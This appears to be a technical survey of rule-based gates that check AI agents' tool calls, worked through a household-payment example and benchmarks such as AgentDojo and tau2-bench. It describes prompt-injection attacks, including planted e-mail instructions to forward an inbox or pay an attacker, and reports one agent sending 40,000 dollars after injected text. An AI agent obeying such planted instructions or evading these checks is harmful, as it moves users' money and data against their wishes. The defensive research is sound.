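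*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which high-risk calls need a signed token that a separate program verifies. After seeing a forged record, three OpenAI models attempted the forbidden call in at least 99.4% of trials. The program rejected every attempt, while at least 97.5% of authorised deletions went through.

The builder has to decide what happens when a gate itself fails. A gate that "fails open" allows the call, and one that "fails closed" blocks it. Reddy and colleagues let their gates fail open so that a programming error wouldn't stop legitimate calls. That is reasonable in an experiment on task success, but a payment gate should fail closed, because a delayed invoice is usually easier to fix than a wrong transfer.

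Failing open can be hard to notice. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has an optional check that asks a language model whether a call follows a security policy. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) found that five of the six paths through this code end in "allow", including those for an empty reply, an unreadable reply and a failed request. Two later guards would block the call on an error, but they never do because the code has already turned the error into an ordinary "allow".

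The wording of a rule also determines what happens when a fact is missing. Datalog treats anything that isn't on record and doesn't follow from the record as false, so a rule that refuses payees on a blocked list will let everyone through if the list fails to load. A rule that allows only the payee in the grant is safer for payments, because it will let nobody through if the grant is missing.

In the banking test in *Only What You've Signed up For*, the recipient check did nothing when the instruction gave no usable name. The paper uses a better method in its travel and office tests, where the system withholds a tool until it has a permitted value for each protected field.

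After a refusal, the agent needs to know what it can do next. In one FORGE test, agents in a drug-safety system had to get a supervisor's approval before querying a government database. FORGE blocked 40 requests over 15 trials and told the agents what was missing. They got the approval, tried again and reached the correct answer in all 15 trials.

Explaining a refusal doesn't always help the agent. In one airline task, the same gate repeatedly blocked gpt-4o-mini, which failed all five attempts. The household gate could return "wrong source account: use A-01", which the agent can act on. If the invoice is over the cap, the agent can't correct the payment, so the message should tell it to stop and inform the user. A limit on repeated refusals would also end loops like the one in the airline task.

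### Restricting what the model can write

A system can prevent the model from writing a bad call instead of refusing the call afterward. Most language models write one token at a time, so software that controls the model can rule out tokens at each step. When a model with public weights writes a call that breaks a rule, AGENT-C goes back to the last acceptable point and has the model continue differently. Most commercial providers don't give users that much control, so AGENT-C has to request a whole new call from their models.

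Going back seems to work somewhat better than requesting new calls. With the small model Qwen3-8B, it completed 42.1% of the shop tasks, compared with 36.5%, and the model wrote 40% fewer tokens. Both methods followed the rules every time.

*Only What You've Signed up For* applies the idea to diffusion language models, which start with a sequence of random or blank tokens and refine all of it over several steps. The paper's system, CoDA, finds the protected fields at each step, such as the tool name and the recipient, and removes tokens that don't fit a permitted value. It has to consider whole values rather than single tokens. If the permitted recipients are Alice and Bob, split into "Al" + "ice" and "B" + "ob", checking each token separately would also allow "Alob".

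The researchers compared this with applying the same rules only at the last step. They used AgentDojo with attacks that adapted to the defence and rules that people had checked:

| Test | Tasks completed, rules at every step | Tasks completed, rules at last step only |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace chat | 66.7% | 35.5% |
| Banking | 44.4% | 0% |

No attack succeeded when the rules applied at every step. Without any rules, attacks succeeded in 95.2% of the chat scenarios and 77.8% of the banking ones. A late correction can leave a call whose parts don't match, such as a permitted tool with arguments meant for a different tool. The banking result probably exaggerates the problem, since with a fixed set of attacks the two methods completed 44.6% and 39.4% of tasks.

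This comparison doesn't show that a rule gate would do badly, because the last-step version overwrites forbidden values, whereas a gate returns the call with a reason and lets the agent try again.

Overwriting a value can also hide a mistake. Suppose the agent confuses two invoices and starts to write a payment of 90 euros to Anna Kessler. If Anna Keller is the only permitted payee, the system will change the payee to Keller. Every field is now permitted, but the payment is still wrong. A gate would have refused the original call and exposed the confusion. It therefore makes sense to use restricted generation to reduce refusals, and to keep a gate that can still refuse a call.

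### When the call changes after the check

Even if a gate approves the right call, the tool can carry out a different one, because the call passes through several layers of software before it runs. Each layer may interpret quotation marks, backslashes or line breaks differently. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intent-execution correspondence" to mean that the executed action matches the one the agent wrote.

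Researchers examined 47,828 commands that two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, had run on developers' Windows computers. They replaced the program at the end with one that only reported its input, so they could see what each layer received without repeating the action. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. Some of the changes merged pairs of backslashes, and in 80.7% of those cases the wrong action ran without any reported error. All ten agent programs in the study changed some calls.

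Changes were much rarer on Linux, where none occurred when the agent program passed the command straight to the shell. Changes can also affect tools with named arguments, although the evidence for this is more limited. On each system, one of four servers with such tools changed a test value. One server, for example, turned a backslash in a web address into a forward slash.

A payment tool with separate fields for amount and payee is therefore safer than a payment command that the agent types into a shell. Suppose a script expects a payee, a note, a source account and a destination account, in that order. Windows PowerShell 5.1 can drop an empty argument, so if the note is blank, the script would take the source account as the note and the destination account as the source, even though the gate had approved the arguments in the correct order.

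Yang and colleagues built a repair called INTACT, which sends the call by a route that the faulty layer doesn't interpret, such as a file, and refuses the call if no such route exists. It recovered 79.2% of the benchmark failures in which a layer had changed a call. But if the repair changes the agent's command to "run the contents of this file", a rule that tests the new command can't check what it does. The gate therefore has to test the original call, and the repair has to make sure that the original arrives unchanged. For payments, an approval code tied to the amount and payee adds a second safeguard.

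The facts around a call can also change between the check and the call, even if the call itself stays the same. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies it in agents that operate a web browser. The page can change after the agent chooses a button, so the same click does something else.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes monitoring for risky pairs of calls and merging the check and the action into a single tool. Together with rewritten prompts, these measures only reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%, according to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

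The household gate has a gap of this kind. It approves a payment to C-017, but the payment tool looks up C-017's bank account number afterwards. If someone edits the contact between the approval and the lookup, the money goes to the new number. To close the gap, the surrounding program should look up the number once, have the gate compare it with the one the user saved, and send that same number to the bank.

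## Generating the rules with a language model and checking them before use

Engineers wrote most of the rules in these gates by hand, and every new policy or kind of task needs more of them. A language model can write rules much faster, from either the user's request or an organisation's written policy. But a gate enforces a mistaken rule as strictly as a correct one, so generated rules need to be checked before use.

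### Rules from the user's request

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model turn each request into a list of permitted tool calls. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. For the household payment, one rule could be:

```
allow pay when { payee == "C-017" and from_account == "A-01" and amount <= 250 }
```

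The model writes this first policy before the agent reads anything from outside, so a hostile e-mail can't influence it. But each rule tests only the arguments of a single call, so it can't enforce the invoice total.

Requests often don't specify everything the agent will need to do. In Progent's main example, the user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an e-mail from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that e-mail. The list requires reading recent e-mails and posting a summary to the chat service Slack, so the model then proposes rules allowing those actions too. One of the recent e-mails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and a model misled by it could propose a rule allowing that as well.

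Progent separates updates that add permissions from updates that only remove them. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

The solver Z3 tests whether the new policy allows only actions that the old one allowed, and any update that fails this test needs approval. For example, replacing Keller with Kessler as the permitted payee would need approval, because the new policy allows a payment that the old one didn't. In Progent's tests, only 6% of updates added permissions, so a user who reviewed all of those would get few approval requests.

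*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model plan the order of the tool calls and write a checklist of parameter values for each. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the checklist stops an injected instruction to book one from London to New York, although both bookings use the same tool. DRIFT allows calls outside the plan if they only read data. If an unplanned call would change or send something, a language model judges whether it fits the user's intent, and DRIFT asks the user for approval only if the model decides it doesn't. An unplanned payment could therefore go through on a model's judgement alone, which is too weak a safeguard.

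*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the generated rules to the user, who can edit them before the agent starts. The rules list permitted and forbidden tools, file paths and network addresses, and the system asks about anything on neither list. In one example, the user wants a summary of some blog posts saved to a single file in a reports folder. The generated rule permits the whole folder, so the agent could also overwrite every other report in it, and a user who skims the list could easily miss that.

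Even when the rules are confirmed in advance, some calls still need approval during the task. On three benchmarks of ordinary work, agents kept 87.4% of their usual success rate when ClawGuard refused every call that needed approval, and 95.1% when it allowed up to three approvals per task. The drop also depended on which model wrote the rules. With no approvals, the success rate fell by 8.1% with GPT-5.4 and by 21.6% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

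### From a policy clause to a rule

*NOMOS* compiles a standing policy document into rules once, before any user makes a request. A person first prepares a fixed list of conditions that the gate can test, such as "the user has not been authenticated". Two tables record which tools can change each condition and which arguments it reads. The compiler then works in four passes. One clause in an online shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start, by looking up their user ID from an e-mail address or from a name and postcode. It goes through the passes like this:

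1. **Parse.** Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses and notes which section each came from.
2. **Extract.** A language model picks a condition from the list and the tools to block while it holds. For this clause it picked "the user has not been authenticated" and every tool in the shop. It reads the policy five times, and the compiler keeps only what a majority of the readings produce.
3. **Resolve.** Code compares the rule with the tool descriptions and the two tables. It finds that two of the blocked tools are the ones that look up the user ID, and removes them from the rule.
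4. **Materialise.** Code writes the finished rule, which blocks ten tools until the customer is authenticated, and stores the original clause beside it.

Only the second pass uses a language model.

### Faults in extracted rules

Without the third pass, the gate would have required customers to log in before they could log in, and no conversation could have got any further. Four of the 53 candidate rules for the shop had this fault. NOMOS's developers counted every structural fault they found in the rules for the shop and for an airline, whose policy produced 79 candidates:

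| Fault | Example | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | A login rule blocks the login tools | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for reading | The agent must ask before checking a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads an argument the tool lacks | An insurance rule covers the tool for changing flights | 8 | 1 |
| No tool can ever satisfy the rule | A login rule applies where there is no login tool | 5 | 0 |
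| The rule covers every tool and the compiler can't narrow it | A compensation rule names no tool | 11 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **29 (37%)** | **7 (13%)** |

The compiler repaired some of these candidates and rejected others. After it merged duplicates and dropped minority readings, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. In a separate trial without any of the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work at all.

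An early version of NOMOS let the model write conditions freely, and some rules came out reversed and blocked what the policy permitted. A household rule with this fault would stop a 320-euro payment because the user had approved it. In the current version, the model can only choose from the list what to block, and code works out the type of rule from that choice. According to NOMOS, the reversals then disappeared.

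A rule that checks a missing argument can fail silently, whereas one that blocks too much usually draws complaints. In one simulated workplace, NOMOS attached a rule about unknown recipients to tools that have no argument called "recipient", so the rule never fired. Of 105 attempted attacks, 15 succeeded, all through tools the rule was supposed to guard. Comparing argument names revealed the mistake without any test runs. The compiler then substituted a broader condition, which stopped all the attacks but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

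The checks were still needed with a stronger model. When a leading commercial model extracted the airline rules, 6 of its 91 candidate rules relied on arguments that the tools don't have. The model also produced a login rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools, none of which can log anyone in.

The checks examine one rule at a time, so they can miss two rules that block each other. For example, one rule might block the approval screen until the agent has looked up the payee, while another blocks the payee lookup until the user has approved the payment. The search for loops in the order constraints would find this pair.

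### Violations with and without the rules

NOMOS tested its finished rules on the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench, with Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model, as the agent. It counted violations among the calls that change data, using separate hand-written rules so that the gate wasn't judged by the rules it enforces.

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% (234 of 353 calls) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
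| Retail | 30.8% (188 of 611 calls) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |

Many of the original violations were second changes that the agent made after the customer had said "yes" only once. If one confirmation may cover several announced changes, the violation rates without the gate drop to 36.8% and 13.6%. The gate still lowers them substantially, to 2.6% and 5.3%.

With the gate, the airline agent made a third as many changes but completed 47.6% of tasks, compared with 39.2% without it. The retail agent's completion rate went from 52.4% to 50.2% with the gate. Either difference in completion rate could be due to chance.

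Two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule accounted for 21 of the 40 remaining retail violations. One limits where refunds may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for the same item. The compiler found candidate rules in only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy and 6 of the 8 airline sections. Testing the existing rules can't reveal a missing one, so a builder should also list every clause without a rule and have someone decide whether it needs one.

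### The two sources compared on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in what an agent reads. It simulates a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office. It combines 97 ordinary tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account, to make 629 attack cases. The attack success rate is the share of these cases in which the attacker achieves the goal.

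NOMOS tested its own gate and Progent on the banking part, which combines 16 tasks with 9 attack goals. Gemma 4 26B was the agent and also wrote Progent's policies.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, automatic policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

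Progent did better in its own tests. With GPT-4o in both roles, it reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% across all four settings, even though it approved every added permission automatically. Shi and colleagues report that it maintained ordinary task success. The first policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5%, and a careful human reviewer brought it to zero. The smaller Gemma model may have written worse policies, which would explain part of the difference.

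The comparison also favours NOMOS because AgentDojo has no written policies, so NOMOS's developers wrote them and revised the banking policy after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks. The 8.3-point gap between the two defences on tasks without attacks could be due to chance, since there were only 16 tasks.

Of the 16 attacks that got past Progent, 12 involved two requests, one to pay a bill "like last month" and one to pay the bill in a named file. Neither request names an account, so a policy derived only from the request had no correct account to check against, and the attacker's account number passed. The other four involved refunds, where the recipient was in the transaction history but not in the request.

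NOMOS stopped these attacks with a standing rule that money may go only to a payee the user has named or one already in the transaction history. The rule also blocked the real payment for the bill in the file, because the account number appeared only in the bill. It could also block a household's first payment to a new gardener unless the user supplied the account number.

Such a rule lowers success on ordinary tasks more when people often want an agent to act on something it has just read. In the Slack setting, ordinary tasks often involve posting to a channel or opening a link that the agent found in a message. The NOMOS rules stopped every attack in that setting but cut success on ordinary tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. In the travel setting, success on ordinary tasks fell only from 75.0% to 70.0%.

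The standing rule also sets no limit on amounts. In 8 of the 288 banking attack runs, the agent followed an injected instruction but paid someone already in the transaction history, and the gate allowed it. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs. In one, the agent sent 40,000 dollars in four instalments although the user had only asked a question. None of these runs counted as a successful attack, because the money didn't reach the attacker. The household grant would have blocked all four instalments, since it ties each payment to an invoice and a total.

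A payment checker needs both the user's request and the standing policy. The request supplies the payee, the invoice and the amount, and the policy limits the payments that any request can lead to. If the request doesn't identify the account, the checker can look for it in the user's saved contacts and prompt the user for it if it isn't there.

Progent applies standing rules first and checks the request's rules only if no standing rule has decided the call. A company rule that allows payments to saved contacts would then let through a payment of 4,000 euros to Anna Keller, because the gate would never check the user's cap. Requiring both sets of rules to allow a payment is safer. ClawGuard avoids part of the problem by using its standing rules only to forbid calls.

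Newer agents resist many of these attacks without added defences. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 withstood all 194 AgentDojo attacks on their own. But when the hostile text was in a skill file, a set of instructions that extends what an agent can do, GPT-5.4 withstood only 65% of attacks on its own and 94% with ClawGuard.

### Replaying rules over past transcripts

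A rule can pass every structural check and still block legitimate work. NOMOS looks for such rules by testing all the rules on transcripts of an agent that had no gate. For each pair of a rule and a tool, it counts how many calls the rule would have blocked in conversations that ended successfully. This requires no new test cases or language model calls.

The method caught a serious mistake in a set of rules for a telephone company. The policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they should be sent. In the replay, it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful conversations. The same condition applied to the tool for reconnecting a phone line, where it blocked none of 44 calls. Deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful protection,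 so the repair should change the condition only for the payment-request tool.

NOMOS flags a pair when the refusal rate reaches 90%, which catches only rules that refuse almost everything. One airline rule blocks the tool for changing reservations, based on the clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". However, the policy lets basic economy passengers change cabin if they keep their flights, which requires the same tool. A later audit found four legitimate upgrades that this rule would have refused. In the replay, the rules together refused 31 of 43 calls to the tool, or 72%, so NOMOS flagged nothing.

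A high refusal rate can be correct. An agent without a gate may have skipped a required confirmation in a conversation that still ended well, so someone has to read the refused calls. The replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, and it doesn't reveal rules that are too lax. For example, a cap of 4,000 euros instead of 400 would refuse nothing in a history of small payments.

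The same problem makes one test of rules for hospital agents hard to interpret. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro translate an 88-rule policy into Cedar, an open-source language for access rules from Amazon Web Services. Cedar's tools checked the translation for syntax errors, conflicts and rules with no effect, and a second model checked whether it matched the policy's meaning. In a replay of 300 ordinary runs, the Cedar rules blocked all 89 in which the agent tried to change a record.

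Mondl and colleagues present this score as evidence that the rules cover much of the policy, but a single rule forbidding all changes would have scored the same. They didn't measure whether agents could still finish their work, though they warn that developers may switch off a gate that is too strict.

### What solvers and provers can guarantee

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, use a solver to test for rules that are too strict as well as rules that are too lax. Before a model writes the policy, their system fixes a floor $L$, the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling $U$, the most that it may allow. If $S$ is the set of requests that the finished policy permits, the solver checks that

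$$L\subseteq S\subseteq U$$

For the household payment, the floor would include paying Anna Keller 240 euros from the household account for the March invoice. The ceiling would exclude paying 401 euros, paying Anna Kessler or paying from savings. A rule with a cap of 40 euros fails the floor test because it blocks the 240-euro payment, and a rule with a cap of 4,000 euros fails the ceiling test because it allows a payment of 401 euros. In each case the solver returns a payment that shows the error, and the model gets it with an instruction to loosen or tighten the rule. NOMOS's structural checks would pass both caps, because the payment tool has an amount to compare with them.

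The solver covers every possible request, including those nobody thought to test. But Cedar stores nothing between requests, so the surrounding program has to supply the running total each time.

The floor and ceiling must also be correct. AutoCedar builds them from small conditions, each approved by a person or a language model. In one of its examples, band members may download an album from a musician's website. If the condition tests only whether someone's role is "band member", members of any band can download the album, and no later check can detect the error. A household condition that the payee's name must be Anna Keller has the same flaw, because the designer and the cousin both have that name.

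Vatsa and colleagues tested policy generation on 200 written requirements, each with a reference policy. When GPT-6-Luna wrote the policies directly, 132 (66.0%) permitted exactly the same requests as the reference. With AutoCedar, the same model matched the reference in 178 cases (89.0%). AutoCedar returned a policy in 197 cases, so 19 policies passed all its checks but still differed from the reference. Some of the requirements may have been ambiguous, because a language model wrote them from formal specifications.

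A program prover works on code instead of a list of rules. *VeriGuard* (2025), as *NOMOS* describes it, generates code for a policy and proves that each function meets a contract. The contract is a Hoare triple, written

$$\{P\}\;C\;\{Q\}$$

which means that if $P$ is true before code $C$ runs, $Q$ is true afterwards. For the household cap, $P$ could be "the total is above 400 euros" and $Q$ "the answer is refuse". The proof then holds for every amount above 400. But if the contract has 4,000 where the user wrote 400, the prover will certify the wrong limit. VeriGuard also uses a language model during each check to match the agent's data to the code's inputs, and the proof doesn't cover mistakes in that step.

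*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling et al., 2025) uses a lighter method. According to NOMOS, the system generates guard code for each tool, along with examples of compliance and violation, and rewrites the code until it passes tests based on those examples. Code based on a misreading of the policy will still pass if the tests are based on the same misreading.

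| Check | What it can establish | A faulty household rule that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Structural checks | The rule fits its tool and something can satisfy it | A cap of 4,000 euros |
| Replay | The rule rarely blocks calls in successful past runs | A cap of 4,000 euros |
| Generated tests | The rule gives the expected answer in the tested cases | A rule that asks at exactly 250 euros, if no test uses that amount |
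| Solver with floor and ceiling | The policy stays within the approved limits for every request | A cap of 4,000 euros, if the approved ceiling is also 4,000 |
| Program proof | The code meets its contract for every input | A rule that allows savings, if the contract leaves out the ban |

Structural checks take milliseconds and catch faults that would disable a gate, so they are almost always worth running. A solver is worth adding when several limits interact or when a model rewrites the rules during a task. A full program proof makes most sense for complicated guard code; the household gate is short enough for a person to read instead.

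All these methods compare one formal object with another, or with past behaviour. The first formal version still depends on how someone reads the original sentence, and a second reader can make the same mistake. Like the generated rules, the hand-written rules that NOMOS's developers used to count violations wrongly blocked basic-economy cabin upgrades, so comparing the two sets could not reveal the error.

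The person responsible for the policy is the best person to catch such mistakes, and concrete cases are easier to judge than code. For the household instruction, the checker could show the user payments of 250.00, 250.01, 400.00 and 400.01 euros, plus a payment to the other Anna Keller and a payment from savings. The user decides what should happen to each payment before seeing the gate's result, and any disagreement points to a rule that needs fixing.

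## Combining rules with similarity scores and learned judges

A rule gate can enforce a cap of 400 euros, but it can't test whether an invoice covers the work the user agreed to. A checker that does both needs exact rules, a model that interprets text, and a way to combine their results into one decision.

### Why a weighted average fails

A simple method is to score every check from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average. Suppose a checker gives similarity a weight of 0.7 and the spending rule a weight of 0.3, and allows any action that scores at least 0.6. The agent tries to pay Anna Keller 4,000 euros. The text of the call has a similarity of 0.96 to the instruction, and the failed rule scores 0:

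$$0.7\times0.96+0.3\times0=0.672$$

The payment goes through, even though the rule detected the violation.

A threshold above 0.7 would stop the overpayment, because a call that fails the rule can't score more than 0.7. But a correct payment described in new words might have a similarity of only 0.55, for a total of 0.685, so the checker would stop it too. Adding rules makes a violation harder to catch if the rules split the same total weight. With six rules at 0.05 each, the overpayment would lose only 0.05 for breaking the cap and would score 0.922.

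An average lets a good result on one check make up for a failure on another. That is reasonable for ranking search results, but a payment of ten times the cap doesn't become acceptable by being on topic. A hard constraint is one that no other evidence can outweigh, so a single failure should refuse the action. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the action meets hard constraint $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $q$ be the score from a learned judge. The checker then allows the action only if

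$$r_1=r_2=\dots=r_n=1\quad\text{and}\quad q\ge\theta$$

The judge can stop an action that passes the rules, but it can't rescue one that fails them.

When any one of several checks can block a payment, their false refusals add up. If five independent checks each wrongly stop 5% of correct payments, together they stop $1-0.95^5$, or about 23%. Exact rules seldom stop correct payments when their inputs are right, but learned judges regularly do, so when a learned judge flags a payment, the checker should usually ask about it rather than refuse it.

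### Letting a model fill in fields

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to fill in part of a record and leaves the decision to fixed rules. Code fills in whatever it can compute, such as whether the task permits the tool or whether an approval is outstanding. The model fills in only the fields that require reading, such as whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted text, and must choose each value from a short list. Because every field has few possible values, the solver Z3 can test the rules against every possible record before deployment, so no solver has to run during a task.

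The developers built the rules with GPT-5.5 over ten rounds, with human review, and tested them on attack cases they had held back. One of the two benchmarks was AgentDojo. The other, AgentDyn, is harder for a checker because its legitimate tasks often require the agent to act on something it reads along the way. With the gate, attacks succeeded in at most 0.7% of AgentDyn cases and in none on AgentDojo. Without it, the rates were 3.6% to 11.1% and 3.1% to 6.9%. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them:

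| Agent model | AgentDyn, no gate | AgentDyn, with gate | AgentDojo, no gate | AgentDojo, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% | 66.7% | 85.7% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% | 61.7% | 85.7% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% | 60.0% | 87.8% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 43.3% | 65.3% | 61.2% |

The rules did not carry over to unfamiliar tools. With rules built for AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10.0% of the ordinary AgentDyn tasks. No attacks succeeded, but a gate that blocks nearly everything would stop attacks too. Human review and the longer refinement also seem to matter. When three models wrote rules by themselves over five rounds, using half the training cases, the same agent completed between 28.3% and 53.3% of tasks.

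The record is the weak point of this arrangement. If the model wrongly marks an account number from an e-mail as supplied by the user, the rules will treat it as if the user had supplied it. In a payment checker, code should therefore fill in the amount, payee and account from the tool call and the contact list, and the model should fill in only the fields that code can't compute.

### Asking a model narrow questions

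*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns each request into a policy, which lists the permitted sequences of tool calls and tests the arguments with code. Where code isn't enough, the policy can ask a language model a yes-or-no question.

For the request "Summarize notes.md and email it to Alice", the policy lets the agent read the file and then send one email to Alice's address. The judge model receives only the file and the draft, and checks whether the draft summarises the file faithfully. A malicious sentence in the file could cause the judge to approve a bad summary, but the policy would still block an email to anyone other than Alice.

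The security test assumed that an attacker controls the agent completely and that every such question gets a "yes". The remaining rules still ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 AgentDojo attacks, depending on the model that wrote them. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks in which the attacks misuse tools the task needs, they ruled out 62.5% to 85% of 40 attacks per model. A simple list of permitted tools ruled out 83% to 87% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 22.5% to 35% on Toolathlon.

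More than four-fifths of the attacks that got through depended on meaning, usually false or harmful content in a message or file. A model might catch some of these, but the test can't show how many, because it counted every answer as wrong. Some of the other failures came from incomplete rules. One policy limited which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who the new recipient could be, so an attacker could have redirected the money.

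Agents completed 1 to 5 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with these policies than without them. Some tasks failed because the model read the request too literally. In one case, it rejected a change to a rent "standing order" because the bank's records listed a one-time payment. The exact checks took less than a millisecond per step, while the model's answers added 1.4 to 3.5 seconds per task. Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, so a service that handles many similar payments would do better to prepare its rules in advance.

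### Using a probability threshold beside exact checks

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how sure the model was. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a gate that uses a decision model called Kev. Kev writes no text and gives a probability for each of a fixed set of answers. Before the agent changes any data, code checks the dates, amounts and counts in the tool records, and Kev answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for a cancellation. The gate treats an answer as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 or less. If a check fails, the gate returns the call to the agent with an explanation.

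One experiment tested the parts separately on the airline tasks of tau2-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Checks before each change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Decision model only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Both | 72.0% |
| None, but every change goes back to the agent once | 50.0% |

Code alone produced most of the gain. Each configuration ran once on about 50 tasks, and the full gate beat code alone by two tasks, which could be chance.

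The last row is a control that more studies should include, since an agent may improve just because it gets a second try. A second try didn't help here. But in a separate test with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the agent, sending back every change, or a random selection of them, raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs as much as the full gate did. On telephone-support tasks, the gate improved the results of all eight agents, but the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

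Several of the design choices would be unsafe for payments. For example, after two revisions of a change, the gate lets the next proposal through unchecked. This keeps a conversation moving, but an agent that kept proposing a forbidden transfer would get it through on the third try. A payment gate should instead stop at that point and tell the user.

The threshold also lets actions through when it is uncertain whether a condition was met. If Kev puts the probability that the customer agreed at 0.30, the answer counts as "yes". A condition that must hold before money moves should instead require a high probability, for example at least 0.95. The developers also dropped any question that flagged more than 10% of the calls to a tool in development runs, which removed 17 of the 86 airline questions. This eliminates questions the model can't answer well, but it could also remove a rule that agents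 often break.

The largest gap was in the questions, which covered the company's policy but not the customer's request. Of 101 incorrect calls in a labelled sample, 42 violated nothing the questions covered, so even a perfect judge could have flagged only the other 59. A household checker with only a bank's policy would have the same gap, because the policy contains neither Anna's name nor the cap.

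A decision model does cost less. Kev cost about 0.17 cents per airline task, compared with 2.3 cents for GPT-4.1 answering the same questions, and success rates were similar.

### Joining rules on sources to a judge of content

The same argument can be safe or unsafe depending on where the agent got it. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) stores the inputs and outputs of every tool as database tables and uses rules to restrict which records an argument may come from. In its main example, a user wants to buy a shirt again. While looking in the user's e-mail for a checkout verification code, the agent reads an advertisement with instructions to buy diet pills. Both purchases are well-formed calls to the same tool, but the rule requires the product number to come from the matching row of the order history, so the call to buy the pills fails.

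If a call breaks a rule, the agent must write its next attempt as a database query that takes the arguments from stored records. For Anna's invoice, the query would select the account number from her row in the contact list, so the agent could not mistype it or copy a number from an e-mail.

Rules that check a detail's source can't help when a legitimate detail and a malicious instruction are in the same document, as they often are in AgentDyn. The system therefore also asks a language model whether a text contains instructions aimed at the agent. Some rules combine both kinds of test. For example, before an agent uploads a file to GitHub, one rule checks whether the file's path matches that of a file the agent has read and asks a model whether the content includes a secret key.

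With Qwen3 235B as the agent, this approach completed 61% of AgentDyn tasks, and no attack succeeded. Nine other defences either completed far fewer tasks or let many attacks through. The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because its developers used a language model to write rules for each benchmark task, used corrected examples from the same benchmark, and checked the results by hand. Across four benchmarks and several agent models, the attack success rate fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%.

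The researchers also varied the response to a violation, which heavily affected how many tasks the agent completed, though attack success was close to zero in every version. Ending the task at the first violation cut task success by 36.2%. Letting the agent continue with only the message "You have violated a security policy" cut it by 10.5%. Naming the failed rule and the permitted sources raised it by 6.5% compared with having no defence. The household gate's refusals name the failed rule for the same reason.

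### What similarity is good for

Similarity is useful for sorting texts when a wrong result does little harm. *SEPM* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find old procedures that might help a team of agents with a new task. The system first decides which procedures are permissible by removing any whose conditions don't hold or whose exclusions apply. It then uses shared words and text similarity only to rank the rest, and returns the top five.

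A checker can use the same similarity ranking to find past cases or policy clauses for a judge to read, but it should not use the ranking to choose which hard rules to run. If it ran only the five rules most similar to the call, the ban on using savings could rank sixth and go unchecked, and the agent could spend the savings. The household gate avoids this by looking up every rule attached to the payment tool.

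A missed match does less harm when the checker permits only what it has listed. Tiffany and colleagues suggest using semantic search to pick the relevant tools before a model writes the policy. If the search overlooked the payment tool, the agent couldn't pay Anna, which would be inconvenient but wouldn't lose any money.

A low similarity score can also send an off-topic step to review, but a high score should never approve a payment, as the audit of similarity gates concluded.

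### Pipelines that still score goals by similarity

SEPM also uses a weighted average to check whether an agent has drifted from its assigned goal. With $s$ for the similarity between the agent's current goal and its assignment, and $J$ for a language model's rating of how consistent they are, from 0 to 1, the drift score is

$$D=0.55(1-s)+0.45(1-J)$$

The system intervenes if $D$ exceeds 0.35. To measure similarity, it turns features of a text into 256 numbers with a fixed formula rather than a trained embedding model.

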